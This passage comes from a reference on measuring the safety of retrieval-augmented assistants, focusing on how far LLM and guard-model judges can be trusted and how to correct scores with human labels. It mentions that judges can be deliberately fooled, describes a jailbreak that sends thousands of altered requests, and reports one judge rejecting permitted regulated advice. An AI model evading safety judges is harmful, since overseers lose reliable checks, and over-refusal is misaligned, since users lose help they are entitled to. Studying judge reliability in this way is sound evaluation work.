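A penalty also works only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged ones about 60%. Withholding the hedged answers would raise a CRAG score, because an answer raises that score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so even the unhedged answers would lower the score on average. When Muhamed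 and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated, but only 68.5% of its most confident responses, including refusals, were right.

These results weaken the case that new scoring rules would bring quick improvement, but they don't refute Kalai and colleagues. The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were spontaneous, and models trained with a penalty might learn to express uncertainty more reliably. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is correct. The best prompt that Peng and colleagues tried also made responses to unanswerable requests much more acceptable. It didn't reduce correctness on TriviaQA, but it did reduce it by five percentage points on Musique. Existing models can therefore avoid at least some bad answers, though sometimes they also give fewer correct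 ones.

### Choosing the exchange rate

A single number is defensible when its users state what each error costs in a particular setting. Suppose the hospital treats a false refusal as one unnecessary phone call to the ward. In 1,000 typical patient questions, one assistant gives 40 wrong answers and 100 false refusals, and another gives 10 wrong answers and 300 false refusals. If a wrong answer is as bad as ten phone calls, the total costs are

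40 × 10 + 100 = 500 and 10 × 10 + 300 = 400

The second assistant is better at that rate. It gives 30 fewer wrong answers but leads to 200 more phone calls, so it remains better as long as a wrong answer is worse than about seven calls. Staff may find that easier to judge than a choice between scores, and they don't need to agree on exactly how many calls a wrong answer is worth.

The questions should also match the intended use. When Yang and colleagues weighted each type of question by how often people ask it, while keeping the same penalty for a wrong answer, the near-tie between ChatGPT Plus and the Meta system became 41.8 to 50.5.

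Errors within a category also differ in severity. A wrong dose may be worse than hundreds of phone calls, while wrong parking information may be no worse than one, so the hospital would need to count them separately. It may reasonably decide that no amount of convenience makes up for a harmful answer to the poisoning question. It could then set a minimum standard for harmful requests and weigh errors against phone calls only when choosing among the assistants that meet it.

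## How language-model judges assign the labels, and where they err

A minimum standard for harmful requests is only as reliable as the labels used to apply it. A hospital could pay people to read a few hundred answers, but could hardly pay them to do so again after every change to the leaflets or the prompt. Most evaluators therefore use a language-model judge to label the answers.

### One judgement, step by step

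Suppose the assistant has answered the poisoning question with the toxic dose from the staff sheet, and a judge has to label the reply.

The evaluator first assembles the text the judge will read. For a harm label, this is normally the question and the answer. The evaluator adds the retrieved documents when scoring grounding and a reference answer when scoring correctness.

The judge also needs a rubric that defines what counts as unsafe. Guard models learn theirs in training. Llama Guard 3's rubric follows the hazard list of the industry body MLCommons. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text. WildGuard's rubric covers privacy violations, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. The toxic dose should fail under all three rubrics. A wrong answer to the remedy question could count as specialised advice on the MLCommons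 list, but none of ShieldGemma's policies clearly covers it.

A guard model typically replies with one word. Before it picks the word, it gives each candidate a numerical score, ℓ. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, a study of guard models on long texts, use the difference between the two scores:

m = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

If m is positive, the model replies "unsafe". When "safe" and "unsafe" are the only two options, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.27 at m = −1.

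The evaluator then needs a threshold. An answer with m = −1 passes if the threshold is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.2. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if ShieldGemma's probability exceeded 0.5 for any of its four policies. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the evaluator can count as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading). In Chen and colleagues' test on short texts, the strict reading gave a sensitivity (the share of unsafe texts labeled correctly) of 88% and a specificity (the share of safe texts labeled correctly) of 85%. Under the loose reading, sensitivity fell to 57% and specificity rose to 96%.

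Software turns the judge's reply into a label, but sometimes there is no usable reply. When Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether answers to harmful questions were accurate, it returned an empty label for 5% of them, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these as inaccurate. If the judge was more likely to return an empty label for the most dangerous text, the published accuracy rates are slightly too low.

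An evaluator who uses several judges also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. *CAREBench* (2026), which describes a child-safety test, compares several such rules. Under one, each of three judges gives the answer a concern rating from 1 to 5, and the answer fails if a weighted average of the ratings crosses a threshold. Under another, each judge labels the answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a single "unacceptable" fails the answer.

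### Judges with and without the documents

A grounding judge needs to read the retrieved documents. Suppose it receives only the driving question and the answer "six weeks". If one hospital's leaflet gives six weeks and another's gives eight, the answer is grounded at the first hospital and unsupported at the second. The judge reads the same text in both cases, so either verdict would be wrong at one of the hospitals. Without the documents, even a more capable judge could only assess whether six weeks sounds plausible, and fluent invented answers usually do. It also couldn't tell whether an assistant that says "the leaflets do not cover this" is right.

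A harm judge needs the documents less, since a toxic dose is equally dangerous whether it came from the staff sheet or from the model's memory. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* that adding the documents can even make the labels worse. They collected about 54,000 answers from eight models to harmful questions, with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Five judges labelled each answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and the passages. Adding the passages changed the label in 5–15% of cases, depending on the judge, and in 8.4% on average.

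The researchers checked 150 of the changed labels by hand. In 64% of them, the judge had been right without the documents and wrong with them. If that share holds for all the changed labels, adding the documents introduced errors into about 5.4% of all labels and corrected about 3.0%, which lowered the judges' accuracy by between two and three percentage points.

A single document caused most of the changes, and adding more made little difference. Telling the judges to ignore the documents reduced the changes but came nowhere near eliminating them. The hospital would do better to use separate judges for harm and grounding, and to give the documents only to the grounding judge.

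### Guard models and prompted general models

A guard model is usually small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, and it applies the same list of hazards to every answer. A general model with a judging prompt can apply any rubric the hospital writes, such as a rule against recommending one implant over another. It can also compare the answer with a document or a reference, and explain its verdict. But its labels depend on the wording of the prompt, as they did when GPT-5 judged the FACTS answers.

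Neither specialized safety classifiers nor general-purpose models are clearly more reliable as judges. Three of the judges in the study by She and colleagues were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, which received the same kind of classification prompt. The gpt-oss models missed fewer harmful questions when the judges labelled questions alone. But when the judges labelled answers, adding the documents changed the smaller gpt-oss model's verdicts more often than any other judge's.

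Some guard models appear to judge the question and largely ignore the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested for this with 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which one answer becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guard model it started from labelled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. That model never reversed the labels in a pair, as a model that misread the answers sometimes would, so the paper concludes that it was judging the prompt. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer, before there was much to judge. A guard like this might mark a reply to the poisoning question unsafe even if the reply only gave a helpline number.

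### Three guard models on the same answers

The three guard models in RAG-Safety-Bench each marked between 14% and 20% of the answers unsafe, but they may have marked different answers. Counting how often two judges give the same label is a misleading measure of agreement when most answers are safe. The table shows the labels two invented judges gave the same 100 answers.

| | Judge B: unsafe | Judge B: safe | Total |
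|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: unsafe | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Judge A: safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judges agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But if each had picked 20 answers at random, they would have agreed on an average of

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

or 68 answers, mostly by both saying "safe". Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, pₑ, from the observed agreement, pₒ, and divides by the most that the judges could have achieved beyond chance:

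κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa of 0.5 here reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe. Of the 28 answers that at least one judge flagged, both judges flagged only 12.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser report a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard. ShieldGemma's kappas with those two judges were 0.47 and 0.48, close to the kappa in the invented example. Given the unsafe rates, a kappa of 0.66 implies that Llama Guard and WildGuard gave the same label to about 90% of the answers. However, they both flagged only a little over half of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

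The share of answers reported as unsafe therefore depends heavily on the rule for combining the judges' labels. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three guard models flagged it, which gave 17.4%. The published rates and kappas imply that requiring all three to flag it would have given about 7%, and requiring only one would have given about 26%.

The differences were largest for particular kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of answers that each guard model marked unsafe, averaged over the five models and four conditions.

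| Subject | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 13.0 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 | 15.8 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 | 19.8 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 21.2 |
| Suicide | 11.8 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |

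ShieldGemma flagged 1 of the 400 answers about fraud and WildGuard flagged 65, probably because fraud fits none of ShieldGemma's four policies well. The majority vote doesn't fully correct for this. Because ShieldGemma almost always voted "safe" on fraud, both other models generally had to flag an answer for it to count as unsafe, so the combined rate was lower than either of theirs. On suicide, which matters more to a hospital, ShieldGemma flagged almost twice as many answers as Llama Guard.

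Despite these differences, the trends across the four conditions were similar with every judge, so the finding that an article containing the answer makes models less safe does not depend on the choice of guard model. The absolute rates did change with the judge, which makes it hard to compare rates between publications. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists differing judges among the reasons safety results are hard to compare across models.

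Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, either. If all three guard models pass a harmful answer because it carries an "educational purposes" caveat, they agree but are all wrong. Finding such errors takes human labels, such as the 6,642 in the next section's audit.

### When the style of an answer changes the label

A judge should give the same label to the same content however a model phrases it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as a formal news text and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals 99–100% of the time, so the rewriting had left the harm intact. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each judge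 missed.

| Judge | Original | News style | Story style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 after they were rewritten in the style of a story. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful answers even in their original form. Llama Guard missed about as many harmful answers after the rewriting as before, but the number of safe answers it wrongly flagged rose from 6 to 9 of 50. Reformatting the answers as bulleted lists made little difference to any judge's results.

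Each of the 50 harmful answers counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's rise from one miss to six could be partly chance. The increases for the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma are harder to attribute to chance. The news style is probably the closest to an answer drawn from an encyclopaedia or a leaflet, and only the HarmBench classifier became clearly worse on it. If retrieval changes how a model writes as well as what it reveals, a judge like the HarmBench classifier could report less harm only because the tone changed.

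Eiras and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the text of an answer can deliberately fool a judge, in the worst cases into labeling every harmful answer as safe.

### Violence and regulated advice

Most tests of safety judges use plainly harmful requests, but a hospital's assistant will more often give answers whose safety is debatable, such as advice that only a qualified person should give. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on both kinds of case. GPT-4o mini answered 300 questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. Six general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged each answer by six yes-or-no criteria.

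The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two judges. The table shows alpha for the English answers, with the uncorrected agreement in brackets.

| Criterion | Regulated advice | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
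| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed on 90% of the helpfulness labels in both columns, but alpha is much lower for regulated advice because nearly all the labels there were the same.

On whether regulated advice was safe, the judges agreed no better than chance. The results in the other languages were similar. (The published figures for French and Farsi are identical for all six criteria, which looks like a copying error, but Arabic, Hindi and Telugu show the same pattern.)

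Much of this disagreement probably comes from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The other judges passed most of it. If one judge rejected every answer and five accepted every answer, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would still agree, giving an uncorrected agreement of 67% and an alpha of about −0.2. Those figures are not far from the reported 74% and −0.04. The judges may therefore have disagreed more about whether an assistant may give such advice than about what the answers said. The study's prompt asked only whether the response was safe. The hospital can settle the question by writing its policy into the rubric.

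A clearer rubric may not help a judge detect missing warnings. The researchers read a sample of Gemini's verdicts and found that it was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. In one case, it marked the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe for lack of warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. A judge like this could easily miss that the assistant left out the leaflet's warning about painkillers and alcohol.

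Individual judges were also inconsistent when the researchers reworded the advice. Gemini's safety labels for different versions of the same answer matched 78% of the time. Some of the label differences may be justified, because the researchers made the recommendation stronger or more cautious in a few versions, and a more confident recommendation can be more dangerous.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. But it shows that a hospital's safety score on regulated advice could depend mainly on which model the hospital chose as the judge.

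### Judges that assess their own work

A judge may also favour text it wrote itself. The best evidence here comes from the construction of RefusalBench, where four models wrote altered questions and each checked all of them. Muhamed and colleagues found that models approved 91.0% of their own one-passage questions and 82.1% of other models' one-passage questions.

Differences in the models' skill or strictness can't easily explain the gap. Each of the four models contributes to both averages as a writer and as a checker, so a model that writes unusually good questions or approves almost everything should raise both about equally.

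The bias was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4, which approved 75.7% of its own items, against 97.3% in cross-evaluation. If the 91.0% is a simple average over the four models, the other three must have approved about 96% of their own items on average. The checkers also agreed poorly with one another, with kappas as low as 0.061, which supports the rule that all four had to approve a question.

These models were checking test questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges of safety, but the same problem could arise whenever a model judges its own answers. In the main RefusalBench test with one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and also had the highest refusal accuracy. Self-preference probably doesn't explain that result, because matching refusal codes left the judge little discretion, though it had more when rating the quality of answers.

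In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o mini both wrote the answers and served as one of the judges. It gave all the regulated advice the same safety label, evidently "safe", in all six languages. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, which had not written the answers, were almost as lenient, so the leniency may have little to do with a model favoring its own answers. The hospital can avoid that possible bias by using a judge from a different company than the model that writes its answers.

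### Long answers full of source text

Retrieval often makes answers longer, because the model summarises or quotes what it has read. If a long answer contains one dangerous sentence among many harmless ones from a retrieved leaflet, the judge may label the whole answer safe, particularly if the judge was trained mostly on short texts.

The closest test is by Chen and colleagues, who took texts that earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe and surrounded them with harmless Wikipedia passages, up to a total of about 32,000 words. Across 15 guard model set-ups, average sensitivity (the share of unsafe texts flagged) fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while specificity (the share of safe texts not flagged) hardly changed.

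To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers also made long texts by repeating the unsafe passage. Sensitivity then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from the harmless text around the unsafe passage. In answers, the guard models caught 84% of the harm when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, and 34% when it made up less than 0.5%.

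As text length rose from about 250 words to about 1,000, sensitivity to harm fell from 86% to 76% for WildGuard, from 66% to 38% for Llama Guard 3, and from 41% to 22% for a larger version of the ShieldGemma model used in RAG-Safety-Bench. Answers in that benchmark could be up to 1,024 tokens long, or very roughly 800 words, so the guard models may have missed some harm in the longest ones. This would be the opposite of the error suspected earlier, in which a guard model mistakes a harmless paragraph on a dangerous subject for harmful help.

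None of this directly tests real answers from retrieval-augmented systems. In Chen and colleagues' texts, the harm is in one place and the surrounding passages don't contribute to it. A model that answers from documents may instead spread harmful details over several paragraphs, which could make them easier or harder to detect. This reference later describes a deployed system in which a safety classifier failed on long answers.

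A response's length alone doesn't always affect its label. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that longer refusals received the same average harm score as short ones. But 96.3% of the refusals got the safest possible score, which left little room for length to make a difference.

One remedy is to split a long answer into pieces, judge each one separately and mark the whole answer unsafe if any piece fails. Combined with a rule for choosing the size of the pieces, this improved the results of six guard models by an average of 22 points across five tests, although the two models that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing. As with grounding checks, splitting can also cause more false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same trade-off on long answers for detectors that check an answer while the model is still writing it. The hospital would need to check how often its judge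 wrongly flags long, harmless answers, because an average over all answers can hide that problem.

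## Checking a judge against people and correcting the score

Evaluators find out how often a judge is wrong by having people label some of the same answers. With enough of these labels, they can also correct the score.

### Getting labels from people

To check the hospital's harm judge, staff should sample answers from their own assistant, because a judge that does well on a public test set may do worse on answers full of leaflet text. They should draw a separate sample for each condition they plan to compare, such as the assistant with and without documents, in case the judge makes more errors in one than in the other.

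At least two people then label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's label, and a third settles disagreements. For questions about doses, one of the labelers should be a pharmacist. For each condition, staff report the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and how often the people agreed with each other. Human agreement matters because labels from two people who agree on only 85% of answers can't show that a judge is right 95% of the time.

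A random sample may contain too few unsafe answers to estimate a judge's sensitivity precisely. If 5% of answers are unsafe, 200 answers will include about ten. A judge that catches eight of those ten could have a true sensitivity from about 49% to 94%. Staff can get more unsafe answers by sampling heavily from those the judge flagged. But they must also sample from the answers it passed, to find unsafe answers the judge missed, and weight the results by how common each group is.

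Evidence for the rule about hiding the judge's label comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems. Each labeller read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. The assessors labelled 22 topics from scratch and another 14 after seeing GPT-4o's label.

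| | From scratch | Shown GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Person and GPT-4o gave the same label | 56% | 72% |
| Person chose "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18% | 19% |

Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, rose from about 0.33 to about 0.57 when people could see GPT-4o's labels. Some of the rise may come from the change of topics. The rest may have come from the labels drawing people's attention to support they would have overlooked, or from people going along with GPT-4o when they were unsure. The most extreme disagreements, in which GPT-4o chose full support and the person chose none, made up about 6% of cases either way. People therefore still overruled GPT-4o when it seemed plainly wrong, and most of the change came from less clear-cut cases. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator who showed people the judge's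 labels would probably report higher agreement than one who hid them.

Human assessors make mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed sentences from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of those from the first set of topics and with the original assessor on 31%. For the second set, the figures were 52% and 37%. The researchers found that assessors had sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and suspect that some had relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes chose partial support when a passage only shared the sentence's theme.

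This second check shows why one person's label is a weak standard. If the human labels contain errors, a good judge will look worse than it is, and any correction based on those labels will also be wrong. The check doesn't show that GPT-4o is generally more accurate than people, because it covers only disputed sentences and rests on one person's opinion.

### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose people label 50 of 1,000 answers unsafe. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 catches 40 of them and wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 safe answers. It agrees with people on about 94% of all answers, slightly less than the 95% for a judge that passes every answer and so catches none of the unsafe ones.

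Kappa distinguishes the useless judge, which scores 0, from the other, which scores about 0.55. But kappa combines missed harm and false alarms into one number and changes with the share of unsafe answers, so evaluators can't use it to correct a safety score. For that, they need separate figures for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser report only agreement and kappa for the two RAG-Safety-Bench judges that they checked against their own labels. The accuracy judge had a kappa of 0.90–0.92 with each researcher, almost as high as the 0.94 between the two researchers. The refusal judge agreed with the researchers clearly less than they agreed with each other. The researchers sampled across the five models and across the judge's labels, so a judge that always gave the same label could not have scored well. However, they report only overall results for each judge,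 without separating answers with documents from answers without them. The accuracy judge's error rate of about 5% could hardly explain the large rise in accurate answers with the oracle article, but it could matter for smaller differences, such as Phi-4's rise from 10.4% without documents to 12.7% with on-topic articles.

The benchmark's unsafe-response rates have less support because they come from the three guard models, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared with each other and with the accuracy judge, but not with people. WildGuard agreed most closely with the accuracy judge (kappa 0.67). This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although an answer can be harmful without containing the specific information the question asked for.

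### Correcting the rate

A judge's flags include the unsafe answers it catches and the safe answers it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the hospital's judge flags 10% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is

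(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 6.7%

In 1,000 answers, that means about 67 are unsafe, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 safe answers, for a total of 100 flagged answers.

If the same judge flags only 4% of answers, the formula gives

(0.04 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 ≈ −1.3%

which is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of answers even when every answer is safe. An observed rate of 4% is therefore compatible with little or no harm, but it gives no usable estimate. Reporting the result as 0% would suggest a precision that the judge doesn't have. The hospital would need more human labels or a judge with fewer false alarms.

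Even a plausible corrected rate can be very uncertain, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.80 comes from 50 unsafe answers and the specificity of 0.95 from 200 safe ones. The 95% interval for sensitivity is about 0.67 to 0.89, which gives corrected rates from 8.1% down to 6.0%. The interval for specificity is narrower, about 0.91 to 0.97, but it gives corrected rates from about 1% to 9%. When harm is rare, most answers are safe, so a small error in specificity affects many more answers than a larger error in sensitivity. The hospital should therefore have people label plenty of safe answers.

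Evaluators often leave out this uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Differences that come from the judge

A judge's errors can also create a difference between two conditions that are equally safe. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are unsafe both with and without documents, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 in both cases. Its specificity is 0.99 without documents but 0.95 with them, because a paragraph about a dangerous subject is harder to label than a short refusal. The observed rates are

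without documents: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 5.5%

with documents: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 9.3%

Retrieval appears to have raised the rate of harm by about 70%, but the true rate did not change. Correcting both rates with the same specificity would not remove the difference, so the hospital has to measure the judge's specificity separately with and without retrieval.

The increase that An and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B, from 0.3% to 9.2%, is harder to explain by false alarms. They could produce it alone only if the guard model wrongly flagged about 9% of safe answers generated with documents and almost none of those generated without them. That seems unlikely but not impossible, and a few hundred human labels in each condition would have tested it.

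More recent TREC results show that grounding scores can go wrong in the same way. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports two support scores for each system on the same 17 questions, one from NIST's assessors and one from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each score is an average over the citations checked, with full support counted as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The table shows four of the systems under the names their developers gave them.

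| System | People | GPT-OSS 120B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 77.8% | 82.2% | 4 |
| gpt41 | 57.3% | 63.2% | 6 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 49.5% | 80.4% | 31 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 41.2% | 68.0% | 27 |

GPT-OSS 120B scores nearly every system higher than people do, but by very different amounts. People scored gpt41 about 8 points above lg_nt_q4d12l3_c, while GPT-OSS 120B scored it 17 points below. The choice of questions can't explain this reversal, even though there were only seventeen, because people and the model labelled answers to the same ones. The human assessors may have made some of the errors, as they did in 2024.

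Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable substitute for people when ranking whole systems, because the two rankings are similar overall. In the 2024 test, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's was above 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. That is good enough to tell strong systems from weak ones, but not to choose between two similar assistants or decide whether one meets a minimum standard of, say, 80%.

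### Prediction-powered inference

A hospital may have thousands of answers that the judge has labelled and only a few hundred that people have. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the two. For an average, it starts with the judge's score on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the small one:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small set

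Suppose the judge rates 85% of 2,000 answers as grounded. People label another 200 answers and accept 80% of them, while the judge accepts 88%. The judge's rate is 8 points too high on those 200, so subtracting 8 points from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 77%. This correction doesn't require calculating the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

The width of the confidence interval depends on how often people and the judge disagree. If they disagree on 24 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is about 4.9 percentage points. With the 200 human labels alone it would be 5.5 points, so the 2,000 extra judge labels help only a little. If they disagreed on only six answers, the margin would shrink to roughly 3 points. A poor judge doesn't bias the estimate, but it barely narrows the interval.

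*ARES* uses this method to correct its trained judges. In tests with sets of 25 to 400 human labels, the method needed at least 150. For real systems built from several retrievers and language models, the 95% intervals were on average 7.4 points wide for the relevance of the retrieved text and 6.1 points wide for the relevance of the answer. The intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time.

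They tested grounding on two sets of answers that people had already labelled, using 200 of the labels for each correction.

| Test set | Judge's accuracy on single answers | Estimated share grounded | True share grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations based on Wikipedia | 62.5% | 47.8% | 45.8% |
| News articles | 84.0% | 83.5% | 85.9% |

In the first set, the judge was wrong about more than a third of the answers, but the corrected estimate was only 2 points off. That is only slightly better than using 200 random human labels without a judge, which would typically have come within 3 or 4 points. The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't make the judge's verdicts on single answers more reliable.

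The method assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the labelled answers as on the rest. In one experiment, the ARES researchers used a single set of 300 human labels to correct the scores of nine artificial systems. Labelling 150 answers from each system would have taken 1,350 labels. They made the nine systems by mixing good and bad examples from the same data in different proportions, so the judge's errors were likely to be similar on all of them. But the TREC results show that a judge can score one real system 4 points too high and another 31 points too high. The hospital should therefore label a fresh sample whenever it changes the model, instead of reusing the old correction.

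### An audit of judges on jailbroken models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest recent check of safety judges. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to 100 harmful requests. The answers came from four open models, which were given the requests both plainly and with four kinds of jailbreak. People rated how far each answer complied with the request, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), even if its instructions would not have worked. Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

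The researchers then selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy also varied with the model and the attack. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

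Changing the threshold would not have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance. The correction formula would not have fixed the scores either. On a balanced set, an accuracy of 57% means sensitivity + specificity − 1 is only 0.14, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about seven.

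Using more judges did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of them mislabelled an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

These errors can make an attack look more successful than it is. One jailbreak sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any answer. Even a judge with a specificity of 0.999 would have a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers. The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the jailbreak from the highest success rate to the lowest. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request before concluding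 that an attack has worked.

The paper contains an error that affects how poorly the judges appear to perform. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 21.6%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also says that the number of answers falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. If so, people considered only about 22% of the labelled answers harmful.

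A fifth judge, based on StrongREJECT, had already flagged all the labelled answers. The researchers labelled only flagged answers to save effort, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal. The 22% is therefore that judge's precision on this mix of attacks, and it is very low. The selection also makes the test much harder for the other four judges. Every harmless answer in it is one that the fifth judge wrongly flagged, and the easy refusals that the other four would have labelled correctly are missing. "Near chance" therefore describes their performance on difficult cases, and their accuracy on all answers would almost certainly be well above 57%.

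For the same reason, the audit hardly measures missed harm. If the StrongREJECT judge passed a harmful answer, no person saw it. Multiplying the judge's rate by its precision doesn't account for missed harm either, since it can lower the rate but never raise it. In the hospital's example, the judge flagged 10% of answers with a precision of about 53%, which would give a corrected rate of 5.3%. The true rate was 6.7%, because the judge had also passed unsafe answers that made up another 1.3% of all answers.

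The audit gave none of its models retrieved documents, so it can't show how well judges label an assistant that answers from leaflets. The hospital's patients will also rarely use jailbreaks, but answers to their plain requests may still be hard to judge, because Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests were among the hardest in the audit.

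## Four safety scores for one deployed system

*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a complete retrieval-augmented assistant that answers questions about World Bank reports, project documents and board minutes. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides digital services to UN bodies, built the assistant on Apertus, an open multilingual model from the Swiss AI Initiative. A team from UNICC and the Swiss university EPFL tested the assistant before its public release. For comparison, they ran GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, in the same retrieval set-up.

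The researchers call the evaluation independent, although UNICC built the assistant and EPFL helped develop Apertus. EPFL (2026) presents the audit as a framework that other public bodies can adapt, so other evaluations could repeat any flaws in its calculations.

The audit has four parts:

- **Harmful requests.** The team sent 733 requests from three public test sets, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.
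- **Out-of-scope questions.** The assistant should decline 696 questions that the World Bank documents don't answer.
- **Factual questions.** The documents do answer another 325 questions.
- **False premises.** The team wrote 110 questions that each take a false statement for granted.

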